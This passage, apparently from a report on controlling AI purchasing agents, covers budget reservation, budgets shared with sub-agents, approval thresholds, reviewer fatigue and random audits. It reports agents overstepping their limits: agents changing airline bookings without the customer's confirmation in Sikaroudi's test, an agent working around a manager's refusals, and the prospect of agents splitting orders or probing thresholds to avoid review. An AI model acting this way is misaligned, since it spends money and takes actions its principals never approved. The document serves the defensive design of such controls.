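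Suppose the software reads the balance for the first proposal, finds $5,000 and approves it. Before it subtracts the $4,000, it reads the balance for the second proposal, finds the same $5,000 and approves that one too. The agent has now spent $8,000 and exceeded its monthly limit by $3,000, although each check was correct at the time. Ten such proposals arriving together could commit $40,000.

The remedy is to reserve the money in the same step as the check. The software approves a proposal only if

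spent + reserved + price ≤ limit

and adds the price to the reserved amount before it looks at any other proposal. In the example, $20,000 is already spent. The first proposal brings the left side to $24,000 and passes. The second would bring it to $28,000, so the software refuses it for lack of capacity.

This matters more for software than for people. An employee seldom submits two orders in the same second, but an agent, or several copies of it, can easily send several at once without having planned to.

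The software also has to decide when to release reserved money. If a payment request times out, the bank may still have received it. Releasing the $4,000 at once would let the agent spend it again when the first payment might still go through. Blackburn and colleagues treat a timeout as an unknown result, which the software must resolve with the payment system before submitting anything new. Under Wang's rule, the money stays reserved once a signed payment has left the software, because the agent could still send it. Both rules can tie up money for payments that never happen, but that costs less than paying twice.

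AP2 deals with simultaneous orders partly by instructing the agent not to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. An agent that broke this rule could send the same mandate to two sellers at once, and neither seller would see the other's order. The credential provider is better placed to notice, because it receives every payment mandate that uses its cards or accounts. But if the mandate allows cards from two providers, each might see only half of the payments, as Waldemar Ratzlaf's banks did.

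### One budget for several agents

A company that gives each of five agents a monthly budget of $10,000 has authorised $50,000 a month in total. That may be what it wants if the agents buy for different departments. It is a problem when an agent can start other agents to help with a task and each of them gets its own budget.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, a software library for controlling what agents can do and when, prevents this by treating a budget as something an agent can hand over but not copy. When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's allowance comes out of its own. An agent with $10,000 that gives a helper $4,000 has $6,000 left, and the two can still spend only $10,000 between them. However many helpers they start, the total stays the same:

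*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ = *B*

where *B* is the original budget and each *b* is one agent's share. The library also refuses to create a helper with unlimited money if the parent has a limit. An early version accepted negative allowances, which increased the parent's budget instead of reducing it, and the next version fixed the error. Whoever builds a similar system should test for this before connecting it to real money.

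Wang uses the same principle but also requires the owner's signature to approve each sub-agent. A sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and the parent cannot approve the sub-agent's requests. Otherwise, an agent could start a sub-agent, let it ask for a large purchase and then approve that request.

Dividing a budget in advance can leave money with an agent that doesn't need it. Suppose a parent agent and its helper split a $10,000 budget. If the parent needs $7,000, which is more than its share, it has to ask for approval even if the helper has spent nothing. Agents can instead reserve money from a single pool as they need it. This avoids the unnecessary request but lets one faulty agent use up the whole budget. A pool suits agents that do similar work at unpredictable times, while separate shares suit tasks whose cost the company knows in advance.

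The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one agent to another. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, the purchasing agent is not allowed to pass on any of its authority. This is the simplest rule for a company whose software cannot yet keep a shared total of spending across agents.

### A count that survives a new identity

A running total also depends on the software recognising the same agent over time. Agents change their cryptographic keys for security, start new sessions and move to new versions. If the total is tied to the key or the session, each new key or session resets it to zero. An agent with a $10,000 monthly limit and a new session every day could then spend about $300,000 in a month.

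Blackburn and colleagues give each agent a permanent identifier that stays the same when its keys change. The registration also names the organisation and the person or role responsible for the agent. A single-session key can prove that a request comes from the registered agent, while the company records the spending under the permanent identifier.

Replacing an agent is harder to handle because the new one is different software. In Wang's protocol, an agent cannot create its own replacement, since the owner has to sign the new agent's certificate and policy. But an owner who retires an agent on the 15th and approves another with the same monthly budget has allowed twice the intended amount, probably without noticing. A single budget for the department or project, shared by all its agents, avoids this.

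Changing the limit can cause the same error. If a manager amends a mandate at Dakota, spending already recorded in that period still counts toward the limit. Dakota does not let anyone change the length of the period, because that would regroup past payments. If the amendment changes which kinds of payee the agent may pay, the mandate must include an overall cap, since some earlier payments may not match any payee under the new rule.

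An AP2 budget belongs to one open mandate, so spending under a second mandate is counted separately. The user has to sign the new mandate, which stops the agent from renewing its own budget. But the user may sign without remembering how much the first mandate still allows, so the signing screen should show the unspent amount under earlier mandates next to the new request.

### How agents have behaved with money

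Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports describe an AI agent that ran a small shop in the company's offices, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. In the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager. The manager approved far more of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently than it refused. A second agent is a cheap way to add an approval step, but a company should check how often that agent refuses requests before relying on it.

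In another episode, an employee suggested contracting to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop could afford it and both agents favoured the idea, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A money limit would not have helped, because the objection had nothing to do with the price. The second agent did not help either, because it missed the same legal problem as the first. A scope limit that sent every fixed-price contract for later delivery to a person would have caught this one, even if nobody had thought of onions beforehand.

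Sikaroudi tested whether agents wait for approval, using 50 tasks from a standard benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. When simulated customers cooperated, the agents followed the rule. Sikaroudi then instructed the customers to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation and to say yes only if it asked again, so an agent could still complete every task properly by asking twice.

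| Model and set-up | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, rule in the instructions | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, rule enforced by software | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1, rule in the instructions | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1, rule enforced by software | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

When the rule appeared only in the instructions, the agents broke it in about a quarter of runs. In one run, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights refused to repeat the request, and the agent made a new booking that nobody had asked for. The enforcing software withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer's latest message contained a "yes". Neither difference in success rates between the restricted and unrestricted agents was statistically significant. With Haiku, in most of the tasks that only the unrestricted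 agent completed, the restricted agent had given up and transferred the customer to a person. Before testing GPT-4.1, Sikaroudi therefore told the restricted agent to explain why it needed a clear answer and ask again.

The counts of zero violations are weaker evidence than the violations by the unrestricted agents, because Sikaroudi used the same keyword test to enforce the rule and to count violations. A customer who wrote "yes, but not that one" would have unlocked the tools. For the unrestricted agents, Sikaroudi read the messages behind 49 of the unconfirmed changes and found only two that arguably gave consent. Both models are also weaker than the best available ones, and the customers were simulated.

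For a company that lets agents spend money, the scoring is as important as the violations. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent had acted without approval, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. An auditor who looks only for bad purchases would miss unauthorised ones that turned out well, so the audit has to compare each purchase with its approval.

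Neither the shop nor the airline experiment shows whether agents split purchases to stay below a limit. The earlier tests with a $500 refund limit come closer to showing this, but those agents stopped after one refund. The reasons to expect splitting are still mostly that an extra order takes an agent little effort and that agents are willing to break other rules to finish a task.

Researchers could test this by asking identical copies of an agent to buy the 60 sensors under different limits, without mentioning splitting. If they told some of the copies that the limit applies to the whole purchase, they could see how much of the splitting comes from agents taking a per-order rule literally. They should also record whether the agents told the manager what they were doing, because the company can object if an agent openly reports five orders.

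### Within the limit but unwanted

Suppose a manager signs a mandate for an agent to buy 12 sensors from an approved supplier for up to $9,600, and the mandate lists three acceptable models. The agent spends the full $9,600 on a listed model that turns out not to work with the warehouse's software. The company cannot use the sensors, even though the price, quantity, item and seller all match the mandate and every signature is valid.

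A good record makes some disputes easier to resolve. If the agent had bought 24 sensors, the record would show that the seller accepted an order outside the mandate's conditions. It would not resolve a dispute over the incompatible sensors, because everyone would agree that the agent stayed within its authority. Card companies do not routinely exchange this kind of information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework that would give sellers, card issuers and networks access to what the consumer authorised.

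The record does not determine who should bear the loss. AP2's documentation presents signed mandates as evidence for deciding whether the user, the agent's developer, the seller or the card issuer is accountable for an incorrect purchase, but the current version does not include a procedure for resolving disputes. Blackburn and colleagues likewise state that their records do not guarantee how courts or payment companies will allocate liability. They add that their checks cannot prevent some losses, such as those that occur when someone deceives a properly authorised person about what an invoice is for.

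Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that an agent may depend on a model, a data supplier, a wallet operator and other agents, each run by a different company. A firm then needs to know whether every important step stayed within its instructions. The sensor order would pass that test too. The supplier's product page might have been unclear, the model might have misread it, or the manager might have forgotten to mention the software. Each explanation implicates a different party, and the mandate provides no basis for choosing among them.

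The supplier has the strongest position, since it received a signed authorisation and delivered what the agent ordered. The company did authorise the purchase, so the supplier does not need to rely on apparent authority. Unless the sensors were faulty or the supplier described them wrongly, the company will probably have to pay, and then try to recover the money from the agent's developer if their contract allows it.

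A designer can reduce the loss without settling who is to blame. The sample order in AP2's documentation includes a 30-day return policy, but none of the standard conditions checks for one. A company could define a condition that lets the agent buy without approval only when the goods can be returned for a full refund, and sends other orders to a manager. The company would then pay the return postage on the wrong sensors and face some delay. Used services and sent emails can't be returned, so for those the company should agree in advance with its suppliers and the agent's developer who pays when an authorised action turns out to be a mistake.

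## Setting several thresholds together

A manager who worries about price, quantity, contract length and terms can set a limit on each and require approval whenever a commitment reaches any one of them. If *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₖ are the measures of a commitment and *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₖ are the thresholds, the commitment passes without review only if

*x*₁ < *T*₁, *x*₂ < *T*₂, … and *x*ₖ < *T*ₖ.

Combining limits helps because an arrangement that lowers one measure often leaves another unchanged or raises it. A lease, for example, can lower the price but lengthen the contract. But each added limit also stops some harmless orders, which someone then has to review.

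### What an extra trigger costs

Let *c* be the cost of a review, and let *L* be the loss that reviewing a particular commitment would prevent on average. The principal wants the thresholds that minimise

total cost = *c* × (number of commitments reviewed) + sum of *L* over the commitments that pass unreviewed.

Each commitment adds either *c* or *L* to the total, so an ideal gate would review exactly those where *L* exceeds *c*. A gate can't measure *L*, so designers use price, units and terms as rough signs of it. Mistakes in both directions are unavoidable. Molander (2014) makes this point about public procurement, where some formal procedures will cost more than they gain wherever the government sets the threshold.

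When price is the only measure, a review that costs *c* breaks even at a purchase price of *c*/*p*, where *p* is the share of purchases that are mistakes. This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of them, the break-even price rises to *c*/(*p* × *d*). For example, if a review costs $50 and one purchase in a hundred is a mistake, catching only half the mistakes raises the threshold from $5,000 to $10,000.

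Carril's model of US procurement has the same structure. The full procedure adds a fixed cost to each contract, while the waste it prevents grows with the contract's value, so the best threshold exempts small contracts but not large ones. The threshold should be lower when more officials do not share the government's goals. The model's estimate of the best threshold is less certain than its logic, because that threshold is well above the contract sizes Carril used to estimate the model.

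Economic theory also supports reviewing only part of what a delegate does. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models a delegate who knows more than the principal but wants to spend too much. If reviews cost little enough, the best rule lets the delegate spend freely up to a threshold and ask for a review to go above it. Reviewing everything is never best, however little a review costs. However, the delegate in this model chooses a single level of spending, so cannot split it to stay below the threshold. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, where neither delegation nor inspection alone reliably comes close to the best policy.

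With several triggers, the principal should judge each one only by the commitments that no other trigger would stop. If a limit on contract length stops 40 orders a month that would otherwise pass, and reviewing them costs $2,000, the limit is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $2,000 a month in losses.

False alarms add up quickly. Suppose each trigger wrongly stops a share *f* of harmless orders, independently of the others. With *k* triggers, the share of harmless orders that go to a manager is

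1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

The table shows the result for 1,000 harmless orders a month when *f* is 2%, assuming there are also 10 bad orders and the gate stops them all.

| Triggers | Harmless orders stopped | Cost of reviewing them | Share of stopped orders that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $1,000 | 33% |
| 3 | 59 | $2,950 | 14% |
| 5 | 96 | $4,800 | 9% |
| 10 | 183 | $9,150 | 5% |

In practice, triggers overlap because a large order is often also a long one, and this overlap reduces the number of false alarms. But with ten triggers, a manager could still read many harmless requests for each one they should refuse.

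### A combined gate for the sensors

Suppose the company that needs 60 warehouse sensors now requires approval for any commitment with:

- a stated price of $10,000 or more per order;
- total payments of $10,000 or more over 12 months, either for one need or to one supplier;
- more than 20 connected devices for one need, counting those in use and on order;
- a term of more than 12 months, counting renewals;
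- an exclusivity or automatic-renewal clause.

The second condition requires two separate totals. If the company kept one total for each combination of need and supplier, an agent could buy 12 sensors from each of five suppliers without reaching the limit.

| Commitment | What stops it | Worth a manager's time? |
|---|---|---|
| One order for 60 sensors, $48,000 | Price, total, devices | Yes |
| Five orders of 12 sensors, $9,600 each | Total and devices, at the second order | Yes |
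| 60-month lease of 60 sensors, $800 a month | Devices, term | Yes |
| Free trial of 60 sensors with automatic renewal and exclusivity | Devices, term, clauses | Yes |
| Tenth monthly order of cardboard boxes, $1,050 each | Total | No |
| 24 scanners to replace broken ones, $2,160 | Devices | No |
| Two-year registration of a web address, $30 | Term | No |
| Design software that renews automatically, $12 a month | Term, clauses | No |
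| One-year monitoring service using the supplier's own sensors, $9,600 | Nothing | Yes |

The gate stops all four original arrangements. The limit on the total does not stop the lease, which costs only $9,600 a year. The device limit stops all four, but it would not apply to a five-year contract for consultants or software.

The monitoring service still passes because its price, total and term stay within the limits and it adds no device to the company's network. The supplier installs 60 of its own sensors, connects them to its own network and sells the company the readings. If the agent signs a new contract every year, the company pays $48,000 over five years without a manager's approval, and leaving gets harder if the supplier holds years of the company's temperature records. Counting each renewal together with the contract it replaces would send the second contract to a manager. A free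 guarantee of another firm's debt would also pass this gate, because guarantees are not on the list of clauses.

### How carefully people read requests

The calculations so far treat *d*, the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, as fixed. Evidence from people who supervise AI agents suggests that *d* falls as the number of requests rises.

Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks until one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

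The testers had less to lose than they would have on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with automated checks. Still, if a purchasing manager caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the break-even order price for a $50 review would rise to about $36,800, and most reviews of smaller orders would waste money.

Programmers who review code written by AI agents also seem to become less demanding over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency does not explain the change. The agents may have improved, and the study did not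 measure code quality directly. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation partly because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A longer wait for approval gives a purchasing agent more reason to split purchases to stay below the threshold, so a company that adds triggers to prevent avoidance can end up encouraging it.

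Some people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and attributes 80 partly to users who had let their agents act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request had not shown what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company should therefore be slow to raise an agent's limit just because a manager has approved its last hundred orders.

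Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when a reviewer tires. If *m* is the number of requests already reviewed and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *m* − *C*)).

Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The lowest figure, 42%, came when the reviewer saw only the 64% of actions that an automated check scored as riskiest. These results depend on the assumed rate of tiring, so they explain how a stricter gate could be less safe but don't show at what point that would happen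 with real managers.

### Fewer decisions with more information

The company can start by removing triggers that rarely catch anything the others miss. To find them, it can log for a month what each trigger would stop before enforcing it. A better measure can also replace a trigger. If the company values contracts over their full term, the 60-month lease counts as $48,000 and reaches the price limit, so the separate limit on length matters much less. Removing the length limit would let the $30 web address through, but also a five-year contract at $100 a month.

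Software can also screen requests before a person sees them. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. It is unclear whether software would do as well with purchases, because a bad contract can look much more ordinary than a command that deletes files. The AI manager in the office-shop experiment, for instance, was far too lenient.

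Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that standing rules can spare reviewers some requests but let more unwanted actions through. In the study, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. These rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every time.

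Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unwanted action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan compared whole designs, so the cause is unclear. Some participants also joined the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people will read carefully just because they receive fewer requests. A rule saves attention only if it decides the matter without asking the user, as "never accept exclusivity" does.

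People seem to think harder about whole plans than about single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about danger, but they at least show that users engage with the plan. The purchasing agent could submit one plan for all 60 sensors, with the supplier, a maximum price and delivery dates. The manager would decide once, and the software would release orders that fit the plan and send back any that didn't. Without a plan, the manager might face four separate requests for 12 sensors and never consider whether the warehouse needs 60.

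If separate requests are unavoidable, each one can show its combined effect with earlier requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from simulated agents, some of them in purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, many of them only when combined with an earlier step.

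| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with one statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

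Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from the combined statement could be due to chance, and the statement brought no improvement for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. A request for the second batch of 12 sensors at $9,600 should therefore at least state that the order brings the total to 24 sensors and $19,200, out of a need for 60, so that the manager doesn't have to work this out.

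### Random review below the threshold

The company can also review a random sample of the orders that no trigger stops. Suppose an employee splits a purchase into *n* orders, the company reviews each order with probability *q*, and any review uncovers the whole split. The chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Splitting saves the employee *G*, the cost of facing the gate, but each extra order costs *c*ₒ in effort. If discovery brings a penalty *F*, splitting stops being worthwhile when

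[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ] × *F* > *G* − (*n* − 1)*c*ₒ.

With *G* at $500 and each extra order costing $50, an employee gains $300 by splitting the sensors into five orders. If the company reviews 5% of orders, the chance of discovery is 23%, and a penalty worth about $1,330 to the employee is enough to deter the split. At a 1% review rate, the penalty has to exceed $6,100. Splitting the purchase into more orders makes discovery more likely. At the 5% rate, an employee who ordered the sensors one at a time would have a 95% chance of at least one review.

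A large experiment in Brazil supports the idea that random audits deter people who have something to lose. Zamboni and Litschig (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, worked with the federal audit agency to raise the annual chance of an audit from about 5% to 25% in 120 randomly chosen municipalities. The share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. The audits had no detectable effect on the quality of health services, where violations were harder to prove and the worst punishment was losing a job, while corrupt purchasing could lead to prison. Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out that some officials moved their corruption to money that the federal auditors did not check.

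What auditors look for also matters. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that auctions in Chile underwent more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and that auditors found twice as many infractions in the auctions. Audits then led officials to use fewer auctions. A company would make the same mistake if its reviewers mostly criticised the paperwork of employees who had sought approval. Reviews of small orders should look for other orders that belong to the same purchase.

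Companies can aim some reviews at clusters of orders just below a threshold. IACRC's *Red Flag* treats these clusters as a strong sign of possible corruption when the orders go to the same supplier. But companies should still pick some orders for review at random, because an agent that orders sensors one at a time leaves no such cluster.

### What replaces the penalty for software

If an AI agent splits orders without anyone telling it to, there is nobody to penalise, so the company needs something else.

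One substitute is reversal, in which the company cancels every order in a split as soon as it discovers one. The agent then loses the purchase, so *F* in the inequality becomes *B*, the value of the purchase to its task. With extra orders costing the agent almost nothing, splitting is a worse choice than facing the gate when

chance of discovery × *B* > *G*.

If *B* is $2,000 and *G* is $500, the chance of discovery has to exceed 25%. For five orders, that means reviewing about 6% of all orders. Reviewing orders this way works only if the supplier accepts cancellations and the agent takes the chance of discovery into account. The experiments described so far did not test whether purchasing agents do so.

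A lower limit or a suspension protects the company even if it doesn't deter the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A company could similarly cut an agent's limit from $10,000 to $1,000 after discovering a split, and suspend the agent after a second split. The change should cover every copy with the same model and instructions, because they are likely to behave the same way. Random review is also more useful for software than for people, because one discovery can lead the company to correct all the copies.

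Refusals need similar treatment. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then carried on using another approach. If a manager refuses an order for sensors, the gate should send that manager any later order meant to meet the same need, whatever its size.

### Secret, graduated and changing thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret prevents a delegate from pricing orders just below it only until the delegate finds it by trial and error. If the threshold is below $50,000, an agent can halve the remaining range with each order by seeing whether it passes or goes to a manager, so nine orders are enough to locate the threshold within $100. A manager might notice the attempts, but secrecy also prevents honest buyers from knowing how long an order will take. The Brazilian auditors' approach is better. They told the 120 mayors that 30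 of their municipalities would be audited, but not which ones. A company can likewise publish its threshold and the share of smaller orders it reviews, but keep secret which orders it will review.

A sharp threshold also rewards tiny reductions that bring an order just below it. If the company reviews every order of $10,000 or more and 5% of the rest, taking $1 off a $10,000 order cuts the chance of review from 100% to 5%. A graduated rule avoids this jump. For example, the company could hold an order worth *v* for review with probability *v*/$10,000, and hold every order above $10,000. A $9,999 order would then almost certainly go to the manager.

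Under this rule, splitting a purchase hardly helps the agent avoid review. Each of the five sensor orders has a 96% chance of review. If the agent orders the sensors one at a time, each order has an 8% chance of review, but the manager has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one. The expected number of reviews is 4.8 however the agent divides the $48,000 into orders below $10,000.

Auditors use the same principle when they sample transactions. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* describes a method in which every unit of money has the same chance of selection, so a $1,000 record is four times as likely to be chosen as a $250 one. An example from the statistics software company SAS sorts expense reports into three levels and samples a larger share of the higher ones.

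For an agent that places $40,000 of routine small orders a month, the graduated rule would produce about four reviews, at a cost of $200. It also works when the gate cannot link related orders, although the manager still has to recognise when an order is part of a larger purchase. The rule never selects free trials, because their price is zero. Employees may also resent a system that delays one $5,000 order and releases an identical one.

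Thresholds also need adjusting over time. If wages and prices rise by 3% a year, a fixed $10,000 limit is worth about $7,400 in today's money after ten years, and it stops more harmless orders. Raising the limit in line with the cost of a review keeps the original balance. A bigger increase needs its own justification, because it can change how much people buy. Carril estimated that raising the US limit from $150,000 to $250,000 would increase spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000 by roughly 8%, mainly through purchases that officials would otherwise have abandoned.

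When prices fall, a company that cares only about its bill can leave a spending cap unchanged. If the cap is meant to restrict how much an agent does, the company would have to keep lowering it, so counting the agent's actions directly is simpler.

### When a single budget is enough

For many agents, a combined gate would be a waste of effort. Suppose an agent buys office supplies with a prepaid card that the company tops up to $500 each month, placing about 50 orders of $10. It cannot spend more than $500 a month, however it divides the orders. Replacing this budget with five triggers that each wrongly stop 2% of orders would cause about five needless reviews a month, which would cost nearly $2,900 a year. If 1% of the agent's spending goes on mistakes, those mistakes cost the company $60 a year.

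A single budget is also easier to run correctly. Nobody has to assign project codes, decide what counts as a device or interpret a clause, and the software only has to reserve money from one total. Employees have only one number to remember. A manager who tops up the card sees the month's purchases together, which may reveal more than a series of separate requests.

This is enough when all the agent's spending goes through the one account, the company can afford to lose the whole balance, and the agent cannot bind the company to pay more later. A prepaid card does not guarantee that last condition, since the company may still owe money on a subscription after the card is empty. The company can prevent this by restricting the agent to one-off purchases from suppliers whose terms it has already accepted.

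A budget is no longer enough once the agent can cause harm that its spending does not measure. The company then needs to add only the limits that match the agent's powers. For example, an agent that also emails customers needs a limit on recipients and a check on what it sends, but not a count of its connected devices.
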